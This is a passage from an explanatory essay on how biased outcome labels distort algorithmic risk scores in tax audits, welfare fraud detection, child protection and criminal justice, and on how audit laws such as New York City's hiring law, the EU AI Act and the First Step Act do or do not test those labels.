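The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023 and introduced a new scoring model for EITC returns in 2024. It also began testing two machine-learning models, one to find ineligible claims and one to find false business expenses. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, 2025) reviewed these changes. The division that handles most EITC audits started 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, down from 183,607 the year before. The IRS had also filled in many of the missing parental records, though more for mothers than for fathers.

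Reducing the number of audits means fewer Black taxpayers are audited, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the ratio between the groups' audit rates. If the IRS halved both rates, Black claimants would still be about three times as likely to face an audit. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity and considered its early analysis of the new model premature to report. In its *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity had also been unable to judge whether the changes would work.

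The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year, but the staff and data this requires have since become scarcer. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reports that the Trump administration put the staff of the Treasury's Equity Hub on leave in January 2025, probably stalling work on audit bias. IRS officials quoted in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that staff cuts would reduce the number of audits, leaving too few outcomes to train or update models reliably.

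The IRS also still faces pressure to pursue improper credit claims. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the share of refundable credits paid improperly rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. In September 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) described audits as still falling overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. There appears to be no public estimate of whether the racial gap has narrowed.

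### Welfare fraud scores

Benefit agencies can investigate claims much as a tax agency can. Coston notes that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim, deliberate or not, as its proxy for fraud.

Counting honest mistakes together with fraud matters if some people find the rules harder to follow. Suppose 2 percent of disabled claimants and 2 percent of others commit fraud, while 8 percent of disabled claimants and 3 percent of others make an honest mistake. A score that is perfectly calibrated to inaccuracy will average 10 percent for disabled claimants and 5 percent for others. Read as a fraud risk, it makes disabled claimants appear twice as likely to commit fraud, even though both groups do so at the same rate.

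In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal assessment of the department's system for checking requests for advance payments. The assessment compared the people the system selected with the results of the checks, and found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. This is a useful test for wrongful suspicion, but it still used incorrect claims as the outcome. Each year the department also reviews a random sample of claims to estimate its losses, and its staff sort the overpayments into fraud, claimant error and official error. The department could compare the system's scores with those categories, which would show how much of the system's success came from finding mistakes rather than fraud.

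Rotterdam used a risk score from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The model was trained on whether past investigations had found a breach of the rules, including unintentional breaches. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data, and described their tests in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). They changed people's characteristics one at a time and found that being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch could raise a person's score. The city had already suspended the system after criticism from its own auditors.

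The journalists' test showed what the model responded to, but not whether those people broke the rules more often. The past investigations couldn't show that either, because they did not cover a representative sample of recipients. Investigating a new random sample of recipients could have shown it.

Amsterdam came closer to such a test. Its Smart Check model, which scored new welfare applications, was trained on labels from about 3,400 past investigations. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), in MIT Technology Review, describes how an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals, and how the city reweighted the training data until the difference had largely disappeared. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to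 investigate, and the city abandoned it.

The pilot is good evidence that a score should be checked on new cases, since the corrected model had looked fair on old ones. But to learn how many incorrect applications both the model and the caseworkers missed, a city has to investigate some applicants whom neither flagged.

### Hospital injuries and child welfare scores

Child protection agencies can't randomly investigate families without causing serious distress, so auditors have looked for records that the agencies didn't create. Phone data on speeding and surveys of crime victims serve the same purpose in policing, and health records do so in hospitals.

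Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016 to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool is trained mainly to predict whether officials will later remove the child from home. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model for Screening Child Maltreatment Referrals* (2020), Vaithianathan and colleagues linked scores for past reports to records from a children's hospital in Pittsburgh. Children with high scores had more hospital visits for injuries, including injuries from abuse, than children with low scores.

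This is evidence that the tool predicts more than the agency's own decisions, because caseworkers don't decide which children are injured. But a score that merely measured poverty could also predict injuries. Most injuries are accidents, and poverty can lead to both accidents and contact with welfare agencies, for example through unsafe housing. An auditor can test for this by comparing children from similarly poor families, or by checking whether the score also predicts illnesses that parents don't cause.

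Hospital records aren't fully independent, either. Doctors have to report suspected abuse, so an injury can lead to a referral as well as follow one. Their suspicion may also depend on a family's race or income. A count of all injuries depends less on doctors' judgement than a count of injuries diagnosed as abuse, but it is a cruder measure of abuse. Hospital records also reveal little about neglect, which prompts many reports and may leave no injury.

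Scores can also be linked to injuries even when the same score means different risks for different groups. Suppose 4 percent of low-scoring white children and 12 percent of high-scoring white children are injured, compared with 2 and 6 percent of Black children with the same scores. High scorers in both groups are three times as likely to be injured as low scorers, but Black children are half as likely to be injured as white children with the same score, so the score overstates their relative risk. The outcome-based audit described earlier would detect this if the hospital recorded injuries equally well for both groups.

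### Expert re-review

Experts can also reassess closed cases without contacting anyone. The auditor draws a random sample of files, removes the score and the original decision, and asks at least two experts to judge each case independently. The less the experts agree, the less the auditor can trust the labels they produce.

Suppose two reviewers read 100 child welfare files. They both judge 15 cases to be serious and 65 not to be, and disagree about the other 20, with each calling ten of those serious. They agree 80 percent of the time, but since each calls 25 cases serious, they would agree on 62.5 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieve:

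(0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.47.

With agreement this modest, a score that disagreed with one reviewer might well have agreed with the other. High agreement would be more reassuring, but it wouldn't show that the reviewers were right, because they read the same file. If the original caseworker recorded every missed appointment by one family but overlooked another's, both reviewers' judgments will reflect that difference. Re-review can't recover evidence that nobody collected, so it works best for finding mistakes in how officials interpreted the evidence they had, such as counting a taxpayer's failure to reply to an audit as an error.

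### Burdens, biased investigators and intent

Random investigation mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong. In the sample of 3,000 claims with a 2 percent fraud rate, 2,940 claimants would be innocent of fraud, and some of them would lose time or money. The IRS typically freezes a refund while it audits a return, and Elzayn and colleagues cite evidence that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for. An agency can reduce the harm by continuing payments during the check and consulting existing records before asking for documents.

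Random investigations also find fewer errors. In the example of 10,000 claims, investigating the 1,000 highest scorers would find about 100 incorrect claims, while investigating 1,000 claims chosen at random would find about 19. That is a strong reason to keep random samples small, but agencies still need them, because an agency that investigates only high scorers can't find out what its score misses. Police can't use random investigations for most crimes, because they have no general power to search people's homes at random.

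Even when cases are selected at random, investigators may search some groups' cases more thoroughly than others'. If 10 percent of the people in each of two groups have made an error, and investigators find 80 percent of the errors in one group and 60 percent in the other, the sample will show error rates of 8 and 6 percent. Having a second team repeat some investigations without seeing the first team's findings can reveal inconsistency, but not a prejudice that both teams share.

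Intent is even harder to establish. An investigator can show that a claimant failed to declare a partner's income, but often not whether the claimant knew about the rule. Suppose the 3,000 investigations find 60 incorrect claims, with clear evidence of deceit in 12, clear evidence of an honest mistake in 30, and no way to tell in the other 18. The fraud rate is then somewhere between 0.4 and 1 percent of claims, before allowing for sampling error. If the agency counts all 18 as fraud, the label again mixes fraud with possible mistakes, and a model trained on it will learn to predict whose mistakes look suspicious.

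## What required audits check, and what follows when a score fails

An organisation can often meet its legal duties without investigating a random sample of people or comparing its score with an outcome closer to what the score is meant to measure. Some rules require an audit that doesn't cover the label. Others cover the data but let the developer choose the test.

### New York City's hiring audits

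The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. If the tool selects people, the city's rules require the auditor to find the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divide it by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

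Neither calculation accounts for how well anyone would do the job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 30 of the men and 50 of the women would do it well. A tool that picks 40 men and 40 women has a perfect impact ratio of 1, even though at least 10 of the men it picks wouldn't do the job well and it rejects at least 10 women who would. Picking exactly the right 80 people would give men a ratio of 0.60. The impact ratio is a form of demographic parity, so it can't reveal errors in the label.

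The law sets no minimum ratio, and an auditor can complete the required work without learning whether the tool predicts sales, supervisors' ratings or something else. Auditors may do more than the law requires, and a low ratio might still prompt an employer to examine the label.

Outsiders learn less than the auditor. Employers must publish a summary that includes the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios, and candidates can ask what type of data the tool uses and where the data came from. The law gives outsiders no right to individual scores, inputs or outcomes. It also doesn't cover a tool whose score counts for no more than some other criterion, unless recruiters use the score to overrule conclusions they reached in other ways.

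Fines are small, up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of use counts as a separate violation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*.

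The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give examples of prohibited risk predictions. Police may not predict terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. A tax authority normally may not identify potential tax criminals solely from a profile based on traits such as dual nationality and number of children. The ban probably also covers a tool that raises a child's risk level because a sibling or friend has a high one.

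All of these examples concern the basis for a prediction rather than the label. A system can fall outside the ban if the assessment also rests on other elements that are "real, substantial and meaningful", particularly verified facts. The ban also doesn't apply to a system that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. It could therefore cover one of two tools trained on the same arrest records but not the other, even if both predict whom police tend to catch.

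The ban generally does not cover predictions about places. The Commission's example is a system that scores areas by past crime rates to help police decide where to patrol, which is the design most exposed to feedback loops. If a system uses an area's score to profile someone who lives there, the result counts as a prediction about a person. The ban may stop police from using a neighbourhood's score directly against a resident, but not from sending extra patrols there and adding any resulting arrests to that resident's record.

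The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that authorities had announced no enforcement action under it.

### The EU's data rules

The Act's data rules come closer to addressing the choice of label. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, credit and law enforcement. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also examine the data for possible biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations" (a feedback loop).

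A developer who trained a score on re-arrest would therefore have to state what the arrests are meant to represent. If the developer said "reoffending", a regulator could ask for evidence. But Article 10 doesn't require the developer to compare arrests with a better outcome measure, and it doesn't specify any other test of the label.

Outsiders have no general right to the data under these rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, describes the technical documentation as information for national authorities and the bodies that assess products. It also lets developers process sensitive data, such as race, to detect bias, but only if other data won't do and no other party can access the sensitive data. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI, without requiring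 them to look for bias. The developer or the agency would therefore usually have to run any outcome-based audit.

The data rules don't apply yet. The same amendment delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the Commission's timeline.

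### Yearly validation in US federal prisons

The First Step Act requires an annual review of the federal prison tool PATTERN and demands more statistical work than New York City does. Reviewers must validate the tool and compare recidivism rates among prisoners in the same risk category, as in an outcome-based audit. But the reviewers measured recidivism as re-arrest or return to custody, which is what PATTERN was built to predict, so the comparison can't show whether those events are a good measure of crime.

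The published review gives counts by race and risk category, so outsiders can see that PATTERN appears to overstate Black men's risk on one outcome and understate it on the other. It does not include the individual records they would need to test a different outcome.

| Rule | Must anyone examine the label? | Outcome in the required check | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring law | No | None | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios |
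| EU crime prediction ban | No | None | No audit data |
| EU data rules, from December 2027 | Partly: developers state what the data should measure | None specified | No general access to data |
| First Step Act | Not expressly | Recidivism, measured mainly by re-arrest | Counts by race and risk category |

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that if an audit begins after an institution has chosen its objective, it may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to identify who chose the objective, name the proxies, and explain why the proxies represent the underlying goal. This would improve on an impact ratio. But an explanation can be plausible and wrong, as it could have been for the hospital score that predicted cost.

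### Data bias profiles

Ceccon and colleagues propose a way to address label bias as part of complying with the AI Act. Their "data bias profile" is a set of numbers that a developer would calculate from a dataset alone and include in its documentation.

One measure is the advantaged group's share of the dataset minus the disadvantaged group's. It is 0.36 in the census income data, where 68 percent of people are men. Another is the AUC of a model that predicts a person's group from the other features. The researchers used this second measure in their experiments on changed labels.

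The number meant to detect label bias is the separation difference. The analyst trains a model to predict the favourable label, then calculates

separation difference = ½ [(AUC_a − AUC_d) + (C_ad − C_da)].

AUC_a and AUC_d are the model's AUCs within the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. C_ad is the chance that an advantaged person with the favourable label outranks a disadvantaged person with the unfavourable one, and C_da is the same chance with the groups reversed. Ceccon and colleagues expected biased labels to raise the result by making disadvantaged people harder to rank correctly.

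To test this, they changed a growing share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels. The separation difference rose in nearly every dataset, while the other two numbers stayed fairly steady. The exception was COMPAS, where the rise was barely noticeable. That is a serious weakness for anyone using the profile on criminal risk scores.

They also compared the profiles of two datasets. The census income data, with people grouped by marital status, showed strong signs of label bias and had features that almost perfectly revealed the group. Removing the feature most correlated with marital status greatly reduced the model's disparities. The employment data, grouped by race, showed weak signs of both problems, and removing a feature made almost no difference. The profile was therefore a good guide to which remedy would reduce disparities, although they measured those disparities against the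 recorded labels.

The separation difference can't show that labels are wrong, because the analyst calculates it from the same labels. In the earlier example, 20 percent of people offended in both districts, but police arrested 10 percent of people in one and 5 percent in the other. If no arrest is the favourable label and the model uses only the district, it can't rank people within a district, so both AUCs are 0.5. But it always ranks people from the lightly policed district higher, so the separation difference is 0.5, which correctly suggests a problem. The difference would still be 0.5 if only 10 percent of people in one district and 5 percent in the other had offended and police had arrested them all, because the records would be identical.

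Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data on groups that really differ. They also give no threshold for excessive bias and call the profile a proof of concept. Their advice to developers seems a better basis for a legal duty. They recommend evaluating several possible labels and using scarce, carefully labelled data to test a model rather than to train it.

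Their results also raise doubts about how much weight regulators should give to Article 10's requirement for "sufficiently representative" data. With the original labels, removing the disadvantaged group entirely from the training data significantly widened the gap in true positive rates in only two of eight comparisons. The researchers warn against treating this as a reason to neglect inclusion. But even a perfectly representative sample of arrest records could still have the wrong label.

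### The case for repair

People who want to keep a score that has failed an audit have several possible remedies. A hospital can train its model to predict illness instead of cost. A benefit agency can collect new outcomes from randomly chosen claims. A court can limit how it uses a score, for example by using it only to compare defendants from the same district if police detect offences at the same rate throughout that district.

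Supporters of repair also ask what would replace the score. Rambachan and colleagues, who propose that public agencies correct for a biased label by changing thresholds, compare models with human decision-makers at private employers.

Some of those employers may want to discriminate. Without algorithms, a regulator who lets employers consider more facts about applicants helps honest employers choose well but also gives prejudiced ones more ways to screen people out. If employers use models and disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can see which facts predict performance and allow only those. Rambachan and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical model, this results in less discrimination than when people make all the decisions.

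The proof assumes that applicants with the same recorded characteristics are equally productive on average, whichever group they belong to. But an employer might train its model on performance reviews, and disclosure would then show only which characteristics predict good reviews. If prejudiced supervisors wrote those reviews, a characteristic could predict a bad review without predicting bad work, so the regulator would still need other evidence about whether the reviews reflect the quality of work. New York City's law also does not provide the disclosure that the argument requires, since employers there publish only summary figures.

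### The case against predicting individuals

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of any particular label. It defines "predictive optimization" as making decisions about individuals based on machine-learning predictions of their future. COMPAS fits this definition, but PredPol doesn't because it scores places. Software that applies fixed rules about who qualifies for welfare doesn't fit either.

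They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems and tested seven objections against each:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
2. Developers can't easily measure what decision-makers care about.
3. The people in the training data rarely match those the system will score.
4. Nobody can predict people's lives very accurately.
5. Changing the algorithm can't fix differences in performance between groups.
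6. Giving people a proper chance to appeal uses up the promised savings.
7. People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues illustrate several of these problems with an imaginary state that grants driving licences to teenagers according to their predicted risk of an accident. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as a proxy. The model works less well than expected, partly because of this proxy and partly because the training data include nobody under 16. Families also move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores. A better label would address only the problem with the proxy.

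The first objection is that even with a well-chosen label, a prediction alone may not be enough to choose the best intervention. Other researchers had argued that it is enough for some policy problems, just as a forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues found no real system for which this was true. In the hospital's care programme, for example, the sickest patients may not be the ones the programme helps most.

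They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate" and that developers and the organisations using them should have to show that the systems aren't harmful, and should not go ahead if they can't.

The argument is convincing about how much fixing a label leaves unsolved, but less so as a claim about every system. The researchers found "concrete or partial" evidence for each objection in each case, so the support for some objections may be weak. They also chose the eight systems because they were consequential and drew the objections from past controversies, so the results don't show how common these failures are. Evidence can sometimes overcome the presumption. An agency could offer a trial like the one in child welfare, where showing workers a score halved the differences between groups in harm to children.

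Wang and colleagues also point out that simple formulas people can work out by hand are an alternative to machine learning, besides human intuition, and are about as accurate for a range of tasks. Using one would make a decision easier to explain and challenge, but it wouldn't correct the label. New York's supervised release tool, for example, just adds up points, but analysts still built it to predict re-arrest.

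The burden of proof matters most when an audit is inconclusive, which is common with arrest data. In the Pennsylvania analysis, for example, a fairly small number of undetected white reoffenders could account for the score's apparent bias, and nobody knows whether police missed that many. A court can keep using such a score if critics have to prove harm, but must stop if the court has to prove that the score is sound. Requiring this proof only for scores has a drawback, however, because a judge who relies on instinct couldn't provide it either.

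### Prediction from an unequal past

Mayson argues in the 2019 law review article *Bias In, Bias Out* that replacing a score with a judge would not solve the problem, because all prediction reflects the past. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the past, any accurate prediction of arrest will rate Black people as higher risk. Judges also learn from the past, so rejecting algorithms means relying on predictions that reflect it less precisely.

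Mayson therefore rejects three common remedies. Removing inputs that correlate with race can't eliminate the disparity without making the predictions less accurate. Adjusting the results to equalise them only makes them reflect existing inequality less accurately, unless someone knows the true rates of offending. Abandoning the algorithm leaves the same inequality in place but makes it harder to see.

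Mayson argues that if no data fairly represent serious crime, the state has no basis for predicting it and should not fall back on an easier target such as "any arrest". By that standard, PATTERN's general score should be dropped, because it predicts almost any re-arrest. Whether the violent score could stay would depend on whether arrests fairly represent violence. They seem to do so roughly in national racial averages, but not from one city to another.

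One reply is that different records of the same past can produce different predictions. The hospital's cost and illness data came from the same patients and the same unequal health system, yet changing the label from cost to illness almost doubled the Black share of the top group. Mayson accepts that the choice of target is the key to racial disparity in prediction. The disagreement is about how often a better target exists, because hospitals have blood tests but courts have little except records that police and courts produced.

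Mayson expects human prediction to be just as unequal as algorithmic prediction, but doesn't measure how unequal human prediction is. The evidence on racial disparities is mixed. The score did better in the New York bail simulation and the workers did better in the research on child welfare decisions, but neither had a good measure of crime or abuse.

Where the data represent serious crime fairly, Mayson argues that officials should, whenever possible, offer people with high scores support instead of restraint. This could greatly reduce the harm from an exaggerated score. In the two-district example, residents of the heavily policed district have twice the score for the same behaviour. Using the score to decide who goes to jail harms them, while using it to decide who gets help finding work or treatment harms people in the lightly policed district, who are less likely to be offered that help.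 The hospital's care programme was already supportive, and its biased score left out Black patients who needed help.
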